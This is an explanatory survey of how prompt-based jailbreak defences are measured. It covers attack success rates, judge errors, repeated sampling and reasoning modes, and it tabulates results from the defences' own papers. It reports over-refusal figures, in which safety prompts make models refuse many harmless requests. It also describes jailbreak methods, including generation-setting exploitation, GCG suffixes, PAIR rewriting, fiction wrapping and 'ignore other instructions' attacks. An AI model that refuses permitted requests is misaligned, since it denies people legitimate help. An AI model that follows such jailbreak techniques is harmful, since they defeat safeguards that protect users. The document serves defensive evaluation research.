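# Comparing prompt-based safety defences fairly across prompt wording and reasoning modes

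## What prompt-based safety defences are and how they are scored

A prompt-based safety defence is text that a developer adds to a large language model's input so that the model refuses harmful requests or handles them safely. The text usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions that a service's operator writes and the model receives before the user's input. The defence does not change the model's weights, so it suits models that a developer can reach only through a paid interface. It adds a few dozen words to the input, and the developer can rewrite it in minutes.

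*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages: training the model, screening the input, modifying the input, intervening in the model's computation, revising the output and screening the output. It puts safety system prompts under input modification. A screening defence uses a separate guard model, which can block a request outright. A safety prompt can't block anything by itself and works only if the model receiving the request refuses, so its effect depends on how that model responds to the prompt's wording.

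### How the pieces become one input

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, write the defence as a concatenation. With a system prompt s, an optional set of demonstrations F and a user's query q, the response is

r = LLM(s ⊕ F ⊕ q),

where ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. Their definitions come with two very short examples of s. "You are a safe AI assistant" is a role-oriented prompt, which tells the model what it is. "Generate safe responses" is a task-oriented prompt, which tells the model what its job is. The versions in their experiments run to between 20 and 30 words each, and both add an order to refuse harmful requests.

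Few-shot demonstrations, the F in the formula, are example exchanges that the developer places before the real request. Wang and colleagues used two sets of three. One contained ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, with ordinary answers. In the other, a user asked for something harmful, such as how to break into another person's account, and the assistant declined and gave a reason.

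The formula omits the step of joining the separate messages into one string. Software must do this because a model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it uses a chat template, a fixed layout of markers specific to each model family. Suppose a tester gives the role-oriented sentence, one demonstration and a request for a bread recipe to a model from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of openly available models. The template writes a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", the role-oriented sentence and a marker that closes the turn. If the tester supplies the demonstration as an earlier exchange, its question gets the same pair of markers with the word "user", and its answer gets them with the word "assistant". The recipe request follows as another user turn. The template then opens an assistant turn without closing it, and the model generates its reply from there.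 The tester could instead paste the demonstration into the system message. The same formula describes both layouts, but the model receives a different string in each case.

Templates also differ between model families. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested three safety prompts on eight models, using each model's own template to join prompt and query. This is sensible because models are trained with particular templates, but it means that the same instruction can be surrounded by different template text in each model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, fixed the system prompts and templates in their benchmark because changes to tokenisation, sampling method or system prompt can make results highly variable.

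### Jailbreaks and judges

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content which its safety training should have led it to refuse. Chao and colleagues give the general form. For a harmful goal G, the attacker looks for any prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

The definition allows P to take any form. A person may write it by hand, a second language model may draft and refine it, or an algorithm may search for it token by token. Testers use the undisguised harmful request as the baseline for measuring these methods. When a defence is in place, the attacker's text enters the formula as q, after the safety prompt and the demonstrations.

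The judge takes the goal and the model's response and decides whether the attempt worked. It may be a human annotator, a list of refusal phrases, a general language model with grading instructions, or a classifier trained for the purpose. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues searched responses to harmless requests for strings such as "I cannot". For harmful requests they used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because a list can't cover every way a model declines, and models sometimes open with a refusal and then comply anyway. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labelled responses by hand and gave that mixed case its own category, partial refusal, alongside full refusal and full compliance. Judges also make mistakes. The six that Chao and colleagues checked agreed with the majority vote of three experts on between 56.0% and 90.7% of cases.

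Verdicts turn into rates in four main ways.

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds that the model complied. If the judge marks 12 goals out of 100, the ASR is 12%, provided that the attacker had one attempt at each; with repeated attempts the tester also needs a rule for combining them.
- Safe rate is the share of responses that the judge labels safe. Wang and colleagues define ASR as one minus this number.
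- Refusal rate is the share of responses that decline the request, whether or not the request was harmful.
- Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

With one response per goal, the first two are often exact opposites. This may not hold when a response is unsafe but doesn't achieve the goal, for instance when a model adds offensive remarks but no usable instructions. A judge that scores safety counts that response as a success for the attacker, while a judge that scores whether the goal was achieved may not.

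Safe rate and refusal rate differ more visibly in a test by Wang and colleagues, who sent 520 undisguised harmful instructions to Pangu-Embedded-7B, a Huawei model, with its reasoning mode on and no defence. They report a safe rate of 75.0% and a refusal rate of 86.2%. Since 25.0% of the responses were unsafe, at least 11.2% must have been labelled both unsafe and refusals. Most likely, the model declined and then supplied harmful material anyway, though judging errors could produce the same overlap. Reporting only the refusal rate would have made this model look safer than reporting the safe rate.

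### One defence, 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests

A safety prompt acts on every request, including harmless ones. To measure this effect, Zheng and colleagues generated 100 pairs of "How to …" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb. For example, one pair asked about capturing a person and capturing precious moments with a camera. They sampled 20 responses to each question. The table gives their results without a safety prompt and with the one Meta published for its Llama-2 models, which they call the default.

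| Model | Harmful: % compliance, no prompt | Harmful: % compliance, default prompt | Harmless: % refusal, no prompt | Harmless: % refusal, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |

On Vicuna, the prompt removed 16 harmful compliances and added 7 needless refusals. The model handled 178 of 200 requests correctly before and 187 after, so the defence helped on balance if both kinds of error count equally. Llama-2-chat already refused all the harmful requests, so the same prompt could not improve its handling of them. It did make the model refuse 17 more harmless requests, which lowered the total from 196 correct to 179. An evaluation that used only harmful requests would have found no difference on Llama-2-chat. All eight models in the experiment are 7-billion-parameter systems from 2023, so the sizes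 of these effects are a poor guide to current models, but the same calculation applies to any model.

To find out why both rates moved, Zheng and colleagues also took the models' internal state at the last token of the input and projected it onto its two main dimensions. Harmful and harmless questions were already separated without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in a direction that made refusal more likely, but did not noticeably widen the distance between them. The prompts therefore mostly made the models readier to refuse, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory has separate measures for readiness to refuse, the criterion (c), and for the ability to tell the requests apart, the discriminability (d').

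A prompt that made a model refuse everything would score an ASR of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Chao and colleagues guard against this by flagging any submission that refuses more than 90% of their harmless requests. This limit is loose, and they describe their refusal test as a quick sanity check.

The over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. Llama-2-chat without a safety prompt refused 4% of the harmless questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model refused more than 60% of the harmless requests that Chao and colleagues wrote. Zheng and colleagues had removed every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 declined, which left clear cases. Chao and colleagues matched each harmless request to the topic of a harmful one and concede that some are borderline. The two teams also used different refusal judges,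 so the requests may not account for the whole difference.

### The test sets that recur

Most of the evidence on these defences comes from four sets of requests. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions and is the oldest standard set for testing whether attacks work, although Luo and Han note that later researchers found duplicates in it. *HarmBench* (2024) provides 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine text with images, and a standard procedure for comparing attacks and defences. JailbreakBench's JBB-Behaviors set pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. XSTest tests for over-refusal using 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

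Studies that name the same test set may use different parts of it. Zheng and colleagues used the first 100 instructions of AdvBench, while Wang and colleagues used all 520. Wang and colleagues also took 300 samples from HarmBench. They describe XSTest as 450 samples for testing over-refusal on benign queries, but 200 of those are unsafe prompts that a good model should refuse. A refusal rate over all 450 therefore mixes correct refusals with mistaken ones.

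XSTest also shows how the definition of a refusal affects how much a defence appears to increase refusals of safe prompts. When Röttger and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a guardrail system prompt, full refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, and full refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. Partial refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 0.8% to 9.2%. When both kinds are counted, the refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 1.6% to 18.8%, about twice the increase for full refusals alone.

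### What a reasoning mode changes

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models in which users can switch reasoning on or off within a single model and cap the number of tokens it spends on reasoning. With reasoning on, the model writes its reasoning between two special markers and then answers. With reasoning off, the template puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model, which saw such examples in training, goes on to the answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, a 2026 comparison of the two Qwen3 settings, confirms that the user's text is identical in both and that only the empty block differs. This allows a paired test of the two settings with the same weights, safety prompt and request.

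Turning on reasoning can visibly change a model's response. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) prints two responses from Qwen3-4B to a request for a leveraged trading plan that would multiply profits tenfold and ignore the risks. The model refused in one sentence with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it began to work through what the user wanted and how leverage works. This is only one example, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. When reasoning is on, the tester must also decide whether the judge sees the reasoning, the final answer or both, since a model may discuss harmful details in its reasoning and then decline.

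Switching a model's reasoning mode off does not guarantee that it stops reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, asked six models ordinary test questions and had a language-model judge look for explicit steps of inference in the visible text before the final answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, still produced such steps in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. The study did not test harmful requests, and a short refusal leaves little room for inference, so the figure may not carry over to them. Still, "reasoning off" describes only a setting, and a tester would have to read the outputs to know what the model did. Luo and Han switched reasoning off for all their target models to isolate what they call base safety behaviour, so their rankings of defences hold only for that setting.

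Each of these choices can change a score even when the defence stays the same. The choice of model can even determine whether a gap between two defences appears. Zheng and colleagues compared the default prompt with a shortened version of it. On Orca 2, harmful compliance was 2% with the default prompt and 3% with the shortened one. On the first version of Mistral's 7B model, it was 20% and 55%. So if defence A scores better than defence B, the gap could come from the tester's choice of exact wording, template, text placement, model, reasoning mode, requests, number of attempts or judge.

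## When two attack success rates can be compared

Whether a gap between two defences' scores on one set of tests supports the claim that one defence makes a model safer depends on what the scores measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a claim holds. It treats an ASR as an estimate of the probability that attacks of a certain kind succeed against a certain system. This probability is the estimand. A claim about relative safety compares two estimands, and the ASRs are only evidence about them. The paper is mainly about comparing attack methods and models, but it counts the system prompt among a model's configuration settings, so adding a safety prompt fits the framework as a change of configuration.

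Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. To call the new treatment superior, a researcher must generalise from these patients to others and argue that three-year survival is a good measure of superiority, given side effects and cost. If the researcher had counted survival at two years in one group and at three years in the other, recruiting more patients would not fix the comparison. They found similar mismatches in well-known jailbreak studies.

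### What an attack success rate estimates

Three things define the estimand. The first is a success criterion, s, which is an ideal rule for whether a response counts as harmful, such as an expert's ruling on whether it breaks the provider's policy. A criterion that covers both the model's reasoning and its final answer is different from one that covers only the answer. The second is a distribution of goals, D, which determines what kinds of harmful request the claim covers and how common each kind is. The third is the set of conditions, which covers what the attacker can see and change and what resources they can use. In an experiment, the judge stands in for s and the test set for D.

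For one attempt at a goal G from this distribution, the estimand is

α = Pr[s(LLM(G), G) = 1].

If the attacker gets K attempts at each goal and needs only one success, it becomes

α_K = Pr[s(R_k, G) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to K],

where R_k is the response to attempt k. Researchers report estimates of both as "ASR", although the second can only equal or exceed the first when the attempts are of the same kind.

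Even a more specific name can refer to different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some researchers use "Top-1" for a success rate where the attack can differ from goal to goal, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack template. If an attacker has two templates and each works on a different half of 100 goals, the first rate is 100% and the second is 50%.

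The paper sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be comparable ("conceptual coherence"), and each ASR must accurately estimate its own estimand ("measurement validity"). Running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee either condition. If a developer trains a new model on the test questions, for example, the test no longer measures the same thing. The procedures don't always have to be identical either. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different materials in English and French. By the same reasoning, a tester can deliver a safety prompt through each model's own chat template and still make a fair comparison, as long as the claim is about the models as developers normally run them.

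A score for one role-oriented sentence estimates the effect of that sentence. The claim that role-oriented prompts generally work better than task-oriented ones is about averages over the many prompts of each type that a developer might write. Testing one prompt of each type provides little evidence about those averages.

### One attempt against 392

The paper's main case comes from Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation in 2023. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's text generation settings. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

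For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search on each goal and generated one response with the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the judge to pick the response made only a modest difference, so the 0.89 is close to the share of goals for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

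They suggest that a closer comparison would score GCG on 392 of the 500 strings it produced during its search. This would equalise the number of responses but not the computation, because GCG also has to calculate gradients at every step. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about response limits in general. A tester therefore has to decide whether the claim is about attackers with equal numbers of queries or equal amounts of computation, since the two comparisons may favour different methods.

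To see how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen). The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because higher temperatures changed how the chances of success were spread across requests. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the one-attempt and best-of-49 rates are both 0.2. If every request has a 0.2 chance of success on each attempt, the one-attempt rate is still 0.2 but the best-of-49 rate is almost 1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings probably had some effect of their own there.

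Chouldechova and colleagues also questioned whether elaborate jailbreaks outperform simply asking again. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 methods, with about 50 attempts per goal, against a baseline of plain requests with one attempt each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different judges. The resampling also used a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues tried, and very high temperatures tend to produce less coherent text that a judge may misread. Even so, a one-attempt baseline is too weak for a method that gets 50 attempts.

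Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, one that rewrites the request and another, DeepInception, that wraps it in layers of fiction. Rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception scored 32% with a single response. When each attack could produce at most five responses, rewriting scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. This limit also reduced rewriting from five searches to one, so the number of attempts may not account for the whole reversal.

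### A defence at one attempt and at 36

The same arithmetic applies to defences. A safety prompt might lower the rate at which a model complies with a harmful request from 30% to 10%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. The last row of the table uses 36 attempts, one of the fixed limits under which Luo and Han compare defences.

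| Attempts per goal | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 67% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 41.0% | 51% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 65.1% | 33% |
| 36 | >99.9% | 97.7% | 2% |

The prompt has the same effect on each response in every row. Yet it would be useful to a developer worried about users who ask once and nearly worthless to one worried about an attacker with a script. Reporting percentage points instead of relative reductions doesn't remove the problem, because the gap grows from 20 points at one attempt to 42 at five, then shrinks to 2 at 36. If one team tests its defence at one attempt and another tests a different defence at 36, readers can't tell from the reported reductions which defence is better.

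The calculation makes three strong assumptions: every goal has the same chance of success, that chance stays fixed from one attempt to the next, and the judge makes no mistakes. The second assumption rules out an attacker who learns from refusals and a provider who blocks the account after several of them.

The first assumption matters most here. Suppose the safety prompt stops two thirds of the goals completely and has no effect on the rest, which keep their 30% chance. The average over all goals is again 10%, so a one-attempt score cannot distinguish this defence from the one in the table. After 36 attempts, however, only a third of the goals have succeeded, and the reduction is still 67%.

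Real goals differ in difficulty. When Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, 4% of them succeeded within 5 attempts and 9% within 80. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, a 4% success rate after 5 attempts would imply 48% after 80. Results across many experiments are also consistent with goals differing in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recounts that researchers found the negative logarithm of the average ASR falls as a power of the number of attempts. If all goals had the same chance, it would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

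Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the shared chance with a distribution. They assume that the goals' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For a large number of attempts N, the expected rate is then approximately

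ASR at N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. A small a means that many goals have a chance close to zero, and the ASR then climbs slowly. In these terms, a safety prompt that pushes many goals close to zero lowers a and keeps its benefit for longer as attempts accumulate.

Their best version of the method used 100 attempts per goal to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini whose ranking reversed within 15 attempts. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and test set, so a tester would need to refit it after adding a defence.

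Other counting rules give other estimands. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule based on repeated success, under which the ASR can drop sharply as the number of repeats rises from 1 to 10. For the defence in the table, requiring success on all three attempts would give an ASR of 2.7% without the prompt and 0.1% with it, a reduction of 96%.

A tester could instead count the attempts that an attacker needs. If each attempt has a fixed chance p of success, the average is 1/p, so the prompt raises it from 3.3 to 10. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in attacking an email assistant, teams made an average of 89, 159 and 506 submissions before their first success against three systems that detect malicious instructions. The spread around each average was larger than the average, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded.

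### Errors from the requests and the judge

Comparing two ASRs with matching estimands can still mislead if the ASRs are measured badly. Sometimes the problem is that requests labelled harmful are not clearly so. The set of 160 "harmful" requests from Chu and colleagues includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy it was meant to reflect. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two.

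Their own figure of 83% comes from the same set, so it is better evidence of the effect of repeated sampling than of how dangerous the model is. A safety prompt that makes a model refuse harmless questions will lower the ASR on such a set, so the tester will record over-refusal as an improvement in safety.

The judge introduces a second error, which has a simple formula. Let α be the true one-attempt success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes by mistake. Out of all responses, a share α are real successes, and the judge counts TPR·α of them. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and the judge wrongly counts FPR·(1 − α). The expected score is the sum:

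E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use it to compare two equally safe systems (α = 0.5 for both) when the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected scores still differ, at 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates in the table follow from these figures.

| Per 100 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
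| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

On system A, the judge misses 12 successful attacks and wrongly counts 8 failed attacks as successes. On system B, it misses 5 and wrongly counts 15 failed attacks as successes. The judge makes 20 errors on each system, so overall accuracy doesn't show the difference.

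#### How a defence can change the judge's errors

A safety prompt may change how a model refuses as well as how often. One wording might produce a one-sentence apology, and another a paragraph that names the dangerous activity, explains the risk and offers an alternative. Both responses are safe, but a judge that reacts to dangerous vocabulary is more likely to flag the longer one. The judge's FPR then differs between wordings, and the comparison has the same fault as the one between systems A and B.

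This effect can be large. In the earlier example, the prompt cuts true one-attempt success from 0.30 to 0.10. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in both conditions, the expected ASR falls from 34% to 18%, a reduction of 47% instead of the true 67%. If the prompt also leads to longer refusals that raise the FPR to 0.25, the defended ASR becomes 31.5% and the defence appears to achieve almost nothing. The error can also make a defence look better than it is. A prompt that left the true rate at 0.30 but made refusals more formulaic, so that the FPR fell to 0.02, would appear to cut the ASR by about 16%.

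There is good evidence that judges respond to style and that their errors vary between systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The 2026 paper also audited judges against 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's agreement with the human labels ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These rates are poor even for difficult material, but people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the easy refusals. The audit shows that the error varies across models and attacks, but it did not test defences, so it does not show how much a safety prompt would change the error.

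Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Under a rule-based judge, an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 36%.

*SARSteer* (2025), which describes a defence for models that take audio input, offers a closer parallel to a safety prompt. Human annotators checked 500 responses without knowing which model or defence had produced each one. The language-model judge flagged 43 responses that the annotators considered safe, because of their topic, and missed 3 that they considered unsafe. This corresponds to an FPR of about 14% and a TPR of about 98%. *SARSteer* concludes that its results, if anything, understate the benefit of the defence. That follows if the judge's error rates are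 the same with and without the defence, but the table pools both conditions, so it can't show whether they are. If the defence produced refusals that were easier to recognise, the benefit could be overstated.

#### Correcting the score

When a tester knows both error rates, the formula can run in reverse:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two rates by running the judge on a small set of responses that people have already labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a similar corrected score with a confidence interval. It also shows that the raw score is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. With system B's error rates, the switch happens at a true rate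 of 75%. A strong defence has a true rate below that, so false positives outnumber false negatives and raise its score. Even a defence that stopped every attack would score 30%.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and attack method. Applying this to defences means labelling a sample of responses from every defended condition and from the undefended model. A single pair of error rates for the whole experiment would correct the judge's average bias but not the differences in its bias between defences.

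The judge's false positives inflate the ASR more when each goal is attempted repeatedly, because one is enough to count the goal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even if every attack failed, a judge with an FPR of 1% and independent errors would produce an ASR of about 39.5% after 50 attempts per goal.

Their experiment with real responses supports the same conclusion. They sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 responses per request, at a temperature of 0.8, the ASR was 100% according to a list of refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a Qwen3 model with detailed grading instructions. One author read the responses informally and estimated an ASR of about 42%. Repeated sampling therefore probably exposed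 harmful responses that a single attempt had missed, but the size of the measured increase depended on the judge.

### Where the argument does not apply

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their argument to red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) when the purpose is to find failures. If a tester discovers that translating a request gets it past a safety prompt, one verified harmful response proves that the weakness exists. The developer can start to fix it without knowing how often it occurs, so no estimand is needed. The argument applies once someone counts such discoveries to rank systems or defences.

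It also leaves the choice of estimand open. A hospital that deploys a chatbot for patients and a company that sells model access by the million queries may reasonably care about different goals and different numbers of attempts. The measure α also does not include over-refusal, which is much like the side effects in the medical trial.

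## What the defences' own papers tested about wording

The papers that introduced the best-known prompt-based defences also include some of the first tests of how wording affects them. Each team tested its own method, usually against one or two rivals. Nearly all the models tested came out in 2023, before reasoning modes were common, so the results are a poor guide to how the defences perform now.

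### Self-reminder

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put reminders before and after the user's query. The first reminder opens with "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and asks for a responsible answer. The second repeats that opening sentence with "Remember" in front. Many jailbreaks at the time told the model to play a character without rules. Xie and colleagues expected that surrounding the query with instructions to be responsible would make the model less likely to accept such a role.

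They combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 harmful instructions to make 580 test inputs, and ran each five times. The reminder cut the average ASR from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), from 20.0% to under 5% on GPT-4, from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama-2 and from 86.7% to 69.6% on Vicuna. They had kept only jailbreak prompts that worked more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT, so the 67.2% applies to selected effective attacks, not to jailbreaks in general.

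Across five runs with the same reminder, the attack success rate (ASR) on defended ChatGPT had a standard deviation of only 0.37 percentage points. This doesn't show how much the ASR would change with a different reminder. Three further tests on ChatGPT used different reminders.

- To test placement, they removed the text on one side of the query. The full version worked best, and the first half alone worked better than the second half alone. They concluded that surrounding the query helps. However, the full version is also longer and repeats its instruction, so the test can't separate the effect of position from that of repetition.
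- To test tone, they wrote versions that reminded, warned or praised the model. All three lowered the ASR, and praise did slightly better. With one text per tone, the small difference could come from some other feature of the wording.
- To test other phrasings, they asked ChatGPT to write five new pairs of reminders. All five lowered the ASR. One pair asks the model to consider the consequences of its response and then to check that it doesn't endorse harm, which is quite far from the original text.

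The wording of the attack also mattered. Xie and colleagues wrote two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's message. The reminder generally still worked against them, but their success rates differed even though they meant much the same thing.

The harmful instructions also had an unusual ending, which asked for responses that began with "YES" so that successes would be easier to detect. The team combined a check for this word with a classifier based on ChatGPT, and read the responses themselves when the two disagreed. The *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"* reports that, in a sample of the tests, the ending raised the ASR without the reminder from 65.7% to 68.9% and lowered the ASR with the reminder from 22.0% to 19.6%. The team considers both changes too small to affect their analysis, but together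 they widen the apparent benefit of the reminder from 44 to 49 percentage points. Differences of this size could be chance, but they could also mean that a few words in the request changed the measured strength of the defence.

### In-context defence

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used examples instead of an instruction. The developer sends a plain harmful request to a model that refuses it, then places the request and the refusal in the conversation before the user's query. Wei and colleagues took requests from AdvBench, collected refusals from Vicuna and used one or two pairs at a time. They tested the defence on GPT-4 and on 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen.

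They offer a simple model of why so few examples might be enough. It treats the language model as a mixture,

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S,

where P_H produces harmful responses, P_S produces safe ones and λ is the weight of the harmful part. Under their assumptions, each refusal is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from P_S as from P_H. After k examples, the odds of the harmful part are therefore at most

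e^(−Δk) · λ / (1 − λ).

If λ is 0.2 and e^Δ is 10, two examples reduce the odds from 1:4 to at most 1:400. In this model, an example's phrasing matters only through Δ, and the order of examples doesn't matter.

The benefit in practice depended heavily on the attack. GCG suffixes optimised on other models succeeded on 60% of requests to undefended Vicuna and 4% with two examples. On Llama-2, the rate fell from 21% to 0%. But PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, still succeeded 48% of the time on Vicuna, down from 59%. When GCG could optimise directly against the defended model, the average ASR on the three open models fell from 65% to 40%. More examples did not always help much. On Qwen, the transferred suffixes succeeded 35% of the time with no examples, 22% with one and 21% with two, a pattern that the mixture model doesn't readily explain.

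Wei and colleagues selected the safe examples three times and reported the average ASR. This is better than relying on one set, but they don't report the spread, so an average of 4% could mean that all three sets scored 4%, or that two scored 0% and one scored 12%. They didn't test different positions for the examples, though they suggest placing them after the existing conversation to counter attackers who add harmful examples of their own. When the safe examples came first, ten harmful examples from the attacker still produced an ASR of 56% on Vicuna.

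They also describe the defence as free of the false refusals that affect filters, citing scores on two general benchmarks, GLUE and MT-Bench, that stayed about the same. These benchmarks consist of ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, so they are unlikely to show whether the model has started to refuse safe requests that look harmful.

### Goal prioritisation

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argue that jailbreaks work because models lack a clear priority between helpfulness and safety. They prompt the model to put safety first, refuse if an answer could be harmful and otherwise help as thoroughly as possible. They follow these instructions with two examples, a question about how to get good grades, which the model answers with advice, and a demand for bomb-making instructions,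 which it refuses.

Each example answer has two labelled parts, "Internal thoughts" and "Final response". The model must use the same format for the real query, so it first writes a short analysis of whether answering would violate the priority and then responds. The defence therefore adds a brief reasoning step to models without a reasoning mode. A developer can hide the analysis from the user.

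Zhang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, chosen because they had the highest ASRs in an earlier study. They used a trained classifier to judge the 1,000 responses and also counted refusals of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Their paper also describes a version of the method that trains the model, but the table covers only the prompt-based version.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, self-reminder | ASR, goal prioritisation | Safe prompts refused, no defence | Safe prompts refused, self-reminder | Safe prompts refused, goal prioritisation |
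|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% | 17.2% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 17.2% | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% | 42.8% | 71.2% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 46.8% | 38.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 35.6% | 79.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 36.4% | 72.8% | 52.8% |

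Goal prioritisation had a lower ASR than self-reminder on every model, and it refused fewer safe prompts on all except GPT-4. It still raised refusals of safe prompts on six of the seven models. In the original self-reminder paper, Xie and colleagues found that the defence made ChatGPT more cautious about borderline safe questions, such as how to buy a gun in California, but that ChatGPT still answered them. On XSTest, however, self-reminder raised the average refusal rate across the seven models from 23.9% to 51.4%.

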